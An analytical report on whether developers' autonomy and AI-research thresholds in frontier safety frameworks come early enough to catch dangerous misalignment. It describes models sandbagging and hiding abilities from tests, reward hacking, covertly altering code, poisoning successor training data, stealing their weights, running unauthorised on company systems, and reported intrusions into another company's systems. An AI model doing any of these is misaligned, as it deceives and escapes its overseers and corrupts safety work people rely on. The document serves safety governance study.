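# Do Autonomy and AI Research Acceleration Thresholds Track When Misalignment Becomes Dangerous?

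## What the thresholds are and what it would mean for them to track danger

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's plan for keeping its most capable models from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have one. Much of each framework deals with people who misuse a model, for example to build a biological weapon. Another part deals with the risk that a model pursues goals nobody gave it and, if it is capable enough, does great damage in the process.

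Strong safeguards cost money and slow research, so developers set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they plan to apply stronger safeguards. For dangers from the model itself, they have mostly chosen three abilities: surviving and spreading without human help, finishing long tasks alone, and speeding up AI research. Some people think a model gains these abilities well before it could do serious damage, while others think it could do such damage before it gains them. Still others object that the thresholds burden capable models that behave well.

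### Misalignment, capability and propensity

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act towards ends its developers and users did not intend. A model can be misaligned without having stable goals of its own. For example, it may have picked up a habit of cheating on tasks because cheating earned a high score in training. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists it as a misaligned behaviour, along with deception and unauthorised access.

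Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how likely it is to do it without being asked. An accountant, for example, knows how to falsify a ledger but is unlikely to do it. Testers measure capability through elicitation, which means assigning the model a task, giving it tools and trying to get its best performance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, run it at its strongest settings, and still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the real world.

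Propensity is harder to measure. The tester has to see what a model does when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it expects to remain able to argue that its models will not commit sabotage, but it does not guarantee this, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

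All three developers treat capability and propensity in roughly the same way. A model's capability determines when the developer has to argue that the model is safe, and the developer may use evidence about its propensity in that argument. OpenAI lists five claims that could support safeguards against a misaligned model: the model cannot act autonomously, holds to human values in new situations, follows instructions reliably, works under effective oversight, or lacks the access it would need to cause harm. Anthropic expects the argument to rely at first on the limits of a model's ability, and later on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about propensity. At its lowest misalignment level, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept the risk from a model that it judges very unlikely to have the harmful propensities.

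### How a threshold brings safeguards into force

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, that signals when existing safeguards leave meaningfully more risk and the developer needs stronger ones. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-2 security standard should stop most opportunistic attackers, while ASL-3 should protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves without state backing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

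OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Google sets its Critical Capability Levels by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Google reasons that a model that reaches none of these levels poses an acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities that severe harm requires. Much of the dispute over thresholds is about this inference, which holds only if no path to severe harm requires less than the listed abilities.

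### The three kinds of trigger

Autonomous replication means a model copying itself to new computers, obtaining resources and continuing to run without human help. Developers meant the threshold for this ability to warn of a model that nobody could switch off. In 2025, Anthropic described the end state as systems that earn revenue and spend it on running copies of themselves in operations that are hard to shut down. OpenAI's definition also includes illegal activity and resisting shutdown, and it counts the ability whether the model follows a person's instruction or acts on its own initiative.

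Long-task completion is how much work a model can finish unaided. It is usually expressed as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Task length is a proxy for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic explicitly treated software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as possible precursors to both replication and automated AI research. OpenAI's variant, Long-range Autonomy, doesn't measure tasks in hours. It concerns whether a model can carry out a long enough series of actions to complete, say, a cyberattack without a person directing it.

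AI research acceleration is the degree to which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. The concern is that abilities might arrive faster than a developer can test for them or build safeguards against them, and OpenAI lists loss of human control over the AI system among the possible consequences. Anthropic added the trigger in 2024 also because automated AI research might be an early sign that research in other fields was about to be automated. This trigger is the least closely tied to misalignment, because a perfectly obedient model could set it off. Google describes the ability as a risk factor that works through misuse and wider disruption as well as through misalignment.

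### How the triggers changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic made autonomous replication a threshold in the first version of its policy, in September 2023. Crossing it would automatically move a model to a higher safety standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, grouped replication, long-range action and self-improvement into a single category, Model Autonomy.

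In October 2024, Anthropic demoted replication from a threshold to a checkpoint, a level that prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not itself trigger the higher standard. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it had come to believe replication at the level first considered did not call for ASL-3.

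The two-to-eight-hour software tasks became the measure for the checkpoint. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place, publish an update on its progress, and begin testing for the full AI research threshold it introduced in the same revision. Anthropic also considered the checkpoint sufficient for ruling out the research thresholds, so a model that could not do the software tasks needed no further testing for them.

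In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Crossing the lower threshold required ASL-3 security and a written case identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and how Anthropic had reduced them. Crossing the higher one required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states. Two months later, when Anthropic exempted itself from defending against certain insiders, it explained that the threat behind AI R&D-4 generally had little to do with stolen weights and was that AI systems would sabotage the company from within. Research skill is presumably linked to sabotage because a model doing a researcher's job would have a researcher's access, but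 the threshold did not mention access.

In April 2025, OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category. It kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category, which has thresholds and safeguards. Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its accounts of how the two autonomy risks would lead to harm were not mature enough.

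This change was larger than the labels suggest. Under the 2025 framework, a model could become far better at acting alone for long periods without that improvement triggering any safeguards. Its autonomy matters once the model reaches High in another category, when OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its lower, entry-level researcher threshold. It added that ruling this out had become difficult and rested on more subjective judgements than it would like. Rather than rely on that determination alone, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later Anthropic completely rewrote its policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. It kept a single, high threshold for automated research and added one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which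 depends partly on how people use a model. Anthropic has since revised the research threshold twice, and in July 2026 it acknowledged that the onset of runaway self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In April 2026, Google added a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not yet severe. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use the details of its own deployment.

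OpenAI's framework still dates from April 2025, but in August 2026 the company wrote that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model, Astra, as Critical, the top level of the scale, for the first time. Astra earned the designation for cybersecurity, an ability that none of the three autonomy triggers measures.

OpenAI's later proposals depend less on what a model can do. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues, whatever level the model has reached. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each step from research to internal use to release. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), OpenAI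 has also asked the industry to agree on shared thresholds, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

### The triggers now in use

The table leaves out thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and other forms of misuse. It includes OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity because that level triggers safeguards against misalignment.

| Developer | Trigger | What it brings into force |
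|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Risk Reports on abilities, propensities and monitoring |
| Anthropic | Automated research and development | Logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, outside review |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, Critical | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
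| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, besides security and misuse safeguards |
| OpenAI | Long-range Autonomy (research only) | Misalignment report, once any tracked category reaches High |
| OpenAI | Autonomous replication (research only) | Possible promotion to a tracked category |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness | Periodic assessments of remaining misalignment risk |
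| Google | AI research acceleration, level 1 | Safety case for deployment; security level 3 recommended |
| Google | AI research automation, level 1 | Safety case for deployment; security level 4 recommended |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Google's security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, where higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers.

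Of the three original triggers, only AI research still has a threshold at all three companies. None of them now requires safeguards based on replication or task length alone. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, its closest equivalent to an early warning about autonomous AI research, calls for better security but does not mention misalignment, while the High level for cybersecurity does. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, interpreted even that requirement as only probable and noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models.

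The entries also differ in how firmly they commit each company. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. It does commit to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has crossed the automated research threshold with a clear lead over its competitors but cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Google recommends its highest security level on the understanding that the whole field adopts it. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

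### What tracking danger would require

Whether a threshold comes early or late depends on the size of the damage in question. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. That standard is clear for an attack, but it fits less well when a model quietly alters its successor's training, or the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe. Such tampering could have worse consequences even if nobody dies at the time.

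Anthropic wrote its standard with such cases in mind, describing sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". This report uses "serious damage" in that sense from here on. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, which points to the weakness of the standard. No one can observe odds directly, and two careful people could examine the same incident and disagree about whether it qualified. The term does not cover lesser harms, such as a breach of another company's systems or the loss of a user's files. Those are evidence about what a model can do and is inclined to do, but only indirect evidence about serious damage.

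A threshold tracks danger if models reach it a little before they could do serious damage. The margin has to be long enough for the developer to build the safeguards, but short enough that the safeguards do not burden many harmless models. Nobody knows how to calculate this margin. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic removed the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise number. Google uses alert thresholds meant to flag that a model may reach a capability level before the next assessment.

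Such a system can fail through a late trigger, where a model reaches the threshold only after it could already have done serious damage. The developer may have set the level too high, or set it correctly but tested badly. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low. A developer can also be slow to declare a crossing. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, and Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that experts thought the models might already have entered a risk category that OpenAI's policy ties to a halt. The intrusion was a lesser harm by Anthropic's standard. If the experts were right, the delay was in judging the models, and a lower threshold would not necessarily have helped.

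A false alarm is the reverse, when a threshold triggers burdensome safeguards for a model that is not dangerous. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A model may be harmless because it lacks the propensity to do damage or because nobody has given it the necessary access, and capability tests measure neither. False alarms are also hard to identify afterwards, since a capable model that has done nothing wrong may be well aligned or may not yet have had the opportunity to do harm. Some false alarms result from a deliberate choice to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever the developer cannot rule that out.

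Lowering a threshold makes late triggers rarer and false alarms more common, and a developer can look for the best compromise. But adjusting the threshold does not help if it measures something that does not determine how much damage a model could do. Suppose a developer runs two copies of one model. One answers questions in a chat window and has no tools. The other can change the code that trains the next model, and few people check its work. Both copies would get the same score on any test of replication, task length or research skill, yet only the second could sabotage the next model's training. Any threshold on that score will therefore be too lenient for the second copy or too strict for the first.

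## The case that capability thresholds come early enough

A low enough score on a capability test might prove that a model could not do serious damage, even though a high score does not prove that it could, because so much depends on the model's access. This is the thinking behind if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delay development if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He calls the ability that triggers the safeguards a tripwire. Karnofsky is not a neutral party, since he is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

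Capability thresholds appeal partly because people who disagree about how close the danger is can support the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models next year gets safeguards next year if they are right, while someone who thinks such models are decades away gives up little beyond the cost of testing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the same case for company policies, saying they should "keep protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have".

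Karnofsky, METR and Anthropic each supply parts of an argument that, applied to misalignment, runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that lacks the ability to do serious damage won't do it, whatever it is inclined to do.
2. Developers can test for that ability before they deploy the model.
3. If they set the threshold below the dangerous level, they have time to build safeguards before a model becomes dangerous.
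4. The threshold therefore works even if nobody knows what the model would do given the chance.

### Why leave motives out?

A threshold based on motives would require measuring them now, which is hard. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, wrote that the science of detecting and controlling misaligned power-seeking was young, and that it was unclear when anyone would be able to do it reliably.

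A model's inclinations may also be easier to change than its abilities. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it decided that safety training would probably not affect whether a model qualified for ASL-3, because anyone with the weights could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic was thinking mainly about theft, but later training could also undo a model's good behaviour by accident.

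The same policy contains the clearest example of a threshold Anthropic deliberately set early. A model would reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing basic skills for gathering resources and surviving without human help. Anthropic thought such a model would still be "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" and unlikely to get past even simple security measures to steal its own weights. Strong security would thus be in place while a model trying its hardest to escape would still fail. The tests were also cautious because they involved no humans trying to stop the model.

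METR's early writing followed similar reasoning. METR thought a developer with a model capable of autonomous replication would need very good security, and that assurance of alignment could substitute for some of that security only in the longer run. This postpones the question of whether the model is aligned until there might be better ways to answer it.

### Testing for inability

Proving that a model can do something catastrophic is difficult and sometimes dangerous, but proving that it can't is easier. If a model can't answer questions about chemistry, it can't guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, so a quick set of questions can replace an experiment that nobody could safely run. Similarly, a model that can't complete a few hours of software work probably can't run its own operation on rented computers for months.

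Karnofsky suggests planning these tests backwards from a "limit eval", the hardest test of an ability that a developer could realistically run within a year or so. For weapons, that might mean having the model coach an amateur through a safe task of comparable difficulty. Developers can then look for tests that are easier to run and that any model capable of passing the limit eval would also pass. A model that fails one of these doesn't need to take the limit eval. If a model passes the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability, since they have no harder test to run.

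METR later published such resources for autonomous abilities, including a set of tasks, software for running them, advice on measuring accurately and an example protocol. It called the protocol a beta and expected to find many mistakes in the collection.

A model can fail a preliminary test and still have the dangerous ability. The test may not measure a true prerequisite, for instance if the model could reach the same result by another route. The model may also refuse a task it can do, or the testers may not get its best work out of it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do. Karnofsky agrees that it will "probably never be possible to fully rule out" a tripwire ability, partly because later improvements to the tools around a model can add to what it can do. Anthropic tried to allow for this by counting abilities a model could gain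 with a little more training.

A more fundamental problem is that a model might fail on purpose. Anthropic's 2023 policy warned that a misaligned model at ASL-4 might be aware enough to hide its abilities in some tests. The inability argument was meant to work without knowledge of a model's motives, but this possibility means developers have to know whether the model was trying. The best reply is that hiding an ability convincingly takes skill that weaker models lack. If developers can establish that a model is bad at recognising tests and deceiving its testers, they can treat its other failures as real. Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness covers similar abilities. But this reply only helps with models that are still bad at deception, so the inability argument becomes less reliable as models become more capable.

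### The safety buffer

Even perfect tests could miss the danger if developers ran them too rarely, because a model could become dangerous between one test and the next. Developers therefore leave a buffer by testing at regular intervals and setting the trigger far enough below the danger point that a model can't reach that point between tests.

For its first buffer, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to place the trigger sixfold below the level it was worried about. At worst, a model would fall just short of the trigger in one test, grow fourfold before the next, and still need another 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

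This buffer only had to cover the gap between tests because Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model reached the trigger before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic would then check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write better tests, update its policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

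A developer that doesn't stop needs a much wider buffer, because the buffer also has to cover the time it takes to build safeguards. The numbers in the table below are invented to show the size of the effect. They assume that models become dangerous when they can finish tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every four months.

| What the developer does | Growth the buffer must cover | Where the trigger must be |
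|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months and stops at the trigger | 3 months (1.7 times) | 24-hour tasks |
| Tests every 3 months and continues during 9 months of work on safeguards | 12 months (8 times) | 5-hour tasks |
| Tests every 6 months and continues during 9 months of work on safeguards | 15 months (about 13 times) | 3-hour tasks |
| Tests every 3 months, continues for 9 months, and its tests detect only half the model's ability | 12 months, plus a doubling for the error (16 times) | 2.5-hour tasks |

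If ability doubled every eight months instead, the developer in the second row could wait until models could finish tasks of about 14 hours. Starting work on safeguards early would also let the developer wait longer. If the safeguards are nearly finished when the trigger arrives, the developer needs little more than the margin in the first row. Karnofsky counts this early start as one of the main benefits of if-then commitments, since a company that has made one has a reason to forecast its models' abilities and staff its safety teams accordingly.

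The drawback of a wide buffer is that the trigger applies to ordinary models. A model that can finish five hours of work is useful to many people and, in this example, far from dangerous. METR worried in 2023 that developers might be unable to build tests that gave reliable early warnings without constant false alarms. Fast progress makes this harder because it requires wider buffers.

Anthropic's sixfold buffer did not last. In October 2024 it disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it said it might need quantitative predictions in future. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. With a four-month doubling time, growth between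 tests would rise from about 1.7 times to 2.8 times.

According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, in February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. They note that an escape clause had always made the promise conditional, and that they had already doubted Anthropic would pause. Outside the narrow circumstances in which Anthropic still commits to delays, its position is closer to the lower rows of the table than to the first, and it needs either an earlier trigger or safeguards that are ready in advance.

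### Why AI research stands in for other dangers

No developer can list, let alone test for, every way a capable model might cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky therefore chose a few abilities that would give warning of the others. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion, and left out some abilities because he thought models would reach another tripwire first. He kept AI research partly because it would give warning of other dangerous abilities.

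The most direct of his several arguments for it is that AI can speed up AI research. He estimated that the top teams had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that a model able to replace them would be like adding hundreds of thousands more. This might produce models that were more likely to develop goals of their own.

The other arguments hold even if no such feedback loop occurs. Developers have a strong incentive to train their models for AI research, experiments are quick, and almost all of the work happens on a computer. Models should therefore become good at AI research before they become good at robotics or weapons research. Long research projects also require planning, coordination and recovery from unexpected problems, and a model would need the same skills for nearly any ambitious project, including one of its own. Finally, different threats often require the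 same safeguards, so strong security for model weights would also help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

This argument is good for dangers that require research skill but much weaker for those that don't. A model could mislead its supervisor or hide a change in code without being able to run a research team. Karnofsky listed planning, coordination and evading oversight among further possible tripwires, and said that tests of long research projects could only partially cover them.

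Whether a threshold gives early warning also depends on its level. Karnofsky's tripwire is a model that can do everything a leading company's main research teams do, at similar cost, or one that dramatically accelerates progress by any other means. This can serve as an early warning for robotics or surveillance, but a model at this level already poses the danger of a feedback loop in AI research. To get an early warning of that danger, a developer would need to respond to a lower level of capability. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's assessment of this risk, objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that models could substantially speed up AI research before they could fully automate it.

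### A model on its own and a model at work

The inability argument is strongest for a model acting alone in the world. Such a model has to get its weights out of the developer's computers, find other computers to run on, pay for them, and avoid the people trying to shut it down. Nobody will knowingly help it. If tests show it reliably fails at one of these stages, its motives hardly matter.

A model working inside an organisation doesn't need to do any of those things, because the organisation has already given it computers, credentials and work to do. Williams and Freund describe the risk behind Anthropic's new threshold for high-stakes sabotage as a model with extensive access to sensitive assets manipulating how its successors are trained or deployed. A model might be able to do this even if it could not keep itself running for a day outside the company.

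A model that can't do the damage still won't do it. But the developer would have to show a different inability, that the model can't make a harmful change that the people and software checking its work would miss. Whether it can depends on who is checking and how carefully, so the developer can't show this once and rely on it in every deployment. Karnofsky also warned that if-then commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up through many smaller incidents. A model that slightly biased the results of hundreds of safety experiments would be closer to the second kind of harm.

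Supporters of thresholds can reply that the early policies did cover internal use. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards included logging everything the model produced inside the company, keeping the logs for at least 30 days, and monitoring them for unexpected attempts to act in the real world. METR advised that a developer unable to prevent dangerous uses of a model should not deploy it even internally. These are the right kind of safeguards, but they applied only once a model could replicate or help with a catastrophic attack. They would come too late if a model could do serious damage from inside the company before reaching either level.

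Testing a model "before deployment" may also happen too late, because a company's staff may use the model long before its customers do, and it could tamper with research during that time. Anthropic's plan to test during training partly addressed this.

### When tests stop ruling an ability out

Karnofsky predicted in 2024 that as models improved, "easy evaluations won't be able to provide either reassurance or clear signs of danger". By early 2026, this had happened to Anthropic in at least two areas.

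Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the result a "zone of ambiguity", in which the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low but didn't have strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and trials of this kind took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.

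The other area was AI research. In its February 2026 statement on Claude Opus 4.6 and the entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It had given the same warning about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable. The report on Opus 4.6, published with the statement, put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible".

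Anthropic had to fall back on subjective judgement because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR thought the survey was little evidence either way because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. In the original report, Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

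METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, based partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field since its release. This evidence is sensible, but some of it came from three months of use after release, and the inability argument requires developers to know the answer before then. Waiting for reports is also a poor way to check for sabotage, which people may not notice.

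On a more favourable view of the episode, the threshold did its job, because approaching it made Anthropic examine the risk of sabotage before the model was clearly dangerous. If a developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it can't rule this out, inconclusive tests lead to more safeguards. Anthropic did this for biology. For AI research, it formally decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but still wrote a report intended to meet the higher standard. It had already used ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models since May 2025, so the report was probably the main thing that declaring a crossing would have added.

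It worked partly because the next step was easy to take. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy was that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. This incentive matters most when the tests are inconclusive, because the decision then rests on the company's own judgement. In *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a critic complains that someone writing such a commitment in 2020 might well have promised to pause if models appeared deceptive or pretended to be aligned, and that models have since done or nearly done both. The example is hypothetical and concerns behaviour, not ability, but Anthropic has twice removed a real threshold as its models approached it: autonomous replication in 2024, and the work of an entry-level researcher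 in 2026. It gave reasons both times, possibly good ones, but a threshold can't provide early warning if the developer replaces it with a higher one before a model reaches it.

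## The case that they come too late, because insider-like harm needs less capability

Even a threshold that no developer ever moved could come too late, if a model could do serious damage with less ability than the threshold measures. People who expect this compare the model to a disloyal employee. Suppose an engineer at an AI company maintains the software that scores safety tests, and she changes a rule so that a certain kind of failure counts as a pass. If nobody notices, the company may release a dangerous model, believing it passed. To do this, she has to understand the code, have permission to change it, and be trusted enough that a colleague approves the change after a quick look. She doesn't have to be able to replace the research team or survive alone on the internet.

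Models already have much of this access. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 working on model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that by April a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worry the company. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic wrote that limited access alone was not enough to rule out any of the dangers.

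Developers designed the autonomy thresholds for a model acting alone, and most of the current research thresholds for a model that can replace or greatly speed up a whole research staff. A model could therefore have an employee's access and skill while remaining below both kinds of threshold.

Anthropic's Model 2, which the company keeps for internal use, may be capable of insider-like harm before it can replace the company's researchers. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, it scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had once solved. The test excluded problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. An employee who could diagnose 63% of such problems would presumably know enough to cause one.

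### How much ability sabotage takes

Anthropic's own estimate places the danger at a fairly high level of capability. In February, it considered serious harm very unlikely as long as models could not reliably do complex technical tasks and people stayed heavily involved in checking their work. It considered the harm "highly plausible" once models routinely did technical work with as little oversight as senior employees have. In April it softened this, saying that the impact would be "higher". Both times it considered the harm at least plausible from models roughly as capable as its own research scientists.

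A research scientist at Anthropic can do more than the entry-level researcher in the threshold that the company dropped in February, but much less than the whole staff. By Anthropic's estimate, the old threshold would have come early enough, but the current one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation, might come late. The delay could be short, because a company with one model as good as a research scientist could run many copies of it.

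In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concerns Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR wrote that a model able to do hour-long software tasks reliably would probably still fall far short of posing a sabotage risk. But METR also criticized Anthropic for not explaining how it judged the difficulty of undermining safety research or poisoning training data. It wrote that without any precautions, sabotage "could conceivably be within reach of current systems".

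These two judgements are compatible if most of the difficulty comes from the precautions. A task that would take the engineer an afternoon becomes much harder if a second team reruns the scoring with its own software.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed frontier models in simulated workplaces doing small versions of what a disloyal employee might do. The models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts in ways that would affect later results. The researchers chose high-stakes scenarios, so their cases can't show how often models would do this in ordinary work, or whether they would get past a real company's checks. But the cases do suggest that models can do these things even if they cannot run a research programme.

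### The eight pathways

Anthropic's risk reports divide the danger into eight pathways. The 2025 pilot included a ninth pathway, leaks that would sabotage the developer, but Anthropic had removed it by February 2026. The April update on Mythos Preview covered only the six pathways that run through Anthropic, because few outside customers had the model.

Withheld effort, which Anthropic calls sandbagging, means a model does worse work than it could. Escape means a model steals its own weights from the developer and then replicates autonomously. Unauthorised internal running means a model operates on the developer's computers without the developer's knowledge or control.

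The table shows what each pathway requires and whether a model would reach an autonomy or research threshold before it could follow that pathway. Entries that name Anthropic give its judgement, and the rest are the author's. "Task length" means the old checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, and "research automation" means a model that can replace research staff or double the pace of progress.

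| Pathway | Ability | Access | Concealment | Reversible? | Which threshold comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld effort in safety research | Enough skill for its full effort to matter | A large share of the safety work | Little, because poor work looks like a limit of ability | Partly, but the lost time is gone | Task length; probably not research automation |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Understanding one experiment well enough to skew it | That experiment's code, data or results | Moderate, because repeating the experiment could expose it | Yes, if found before anyone relies on the result | Probably task length; not research automation |
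| Hidden flaws in code | Good programming, and a later model able to use the flaw | Permission to change important code | High, until the later model acts | Yes, if found in time | Probably task length; not research automation |
| Poisoned training data | Knowing how data shapes a model's behaviour | Data for training a successor | High, because the successor will face tests | Yes, by retraining at great cost | Possibly none |
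| Escape | Stealing weights, then finding money and computers | The weights and a route out | High at first, then constant | No, according to Anthropic | Replication, almost by definition |
| Unauthorised internal running | Long, skilled work on the company's systems | Computers and credentials | Very high and lasting | No, according to Anthropic | Task length; perhaps not replication, since the company supplies the computers |
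| Harm to research at other AI developers | Good research or programming | Whatever the customer grants | Moderate to high | Yes, if the customer finds it in time | Probably task length; not research automation |
| Harm to government decisions | Plausible, slanted analysis | Officials' questions and documents | Little, if the slant passes for judgement | Sometimes; some decisions are final | None measures this ability |

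The claim that thresholds come too late is weakest for escape, because a replication threshold set low enough would give warning. It is strongest for poisoned training data and slanted advice to governments, because a model might manage either without long independent work. Most of the other pathways probably require capability above the old task-length checkpoint, but that doesn't help much in practice because no developer now requires safeguards at that point.

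The reversibility column depends heavily on whether staff discover the tampering. In its August report, Anthropic treats tampering inside the company as reversible unless it leads to a model escaping or running without authorisation. Staff can delete a hidden flaw or retrain a model on clean data, but only if they know about the problem. If they have already used a skewed safety result to justify releasing a model, correcting the result won't undo the release.

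Anthropic argues that these eight pathways cover the risk well enough. The blogger thezvi disagrees, and compares the list to a test whose answers the company knew beforehand. Dealing with eight dangers it had already thought of is little evidence of how it would handle one it had not. Anthropic has also narrowed its definition of sabotage, which in February included damage a model did inadvertently. By April the company had excluded "honest mistakes", though it still counts the side effects of misaligned actions.

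### How Anthropic adds up the risk

In April, Anthropic divided the risk into the chance that a model would attempt something harmful and the chance that the attempt would succeed. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2, breaks the risk down further.

It treats misalignment as a property of one computation in one context. A computation is misaligned if it could affect what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable. A computation can meet this definition even if nobody can observe it.

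Anthropic then asks whether it already knows about the misalignment. It counts a form of misalignment as known if it has reason to think that form probably exists. One example is its models' willingness to break rules to finish a difficult task. Unknown misalignment matters to the calculation when it is severe, meaning it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

Anthropic also asks how widely the misalignment occurs. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

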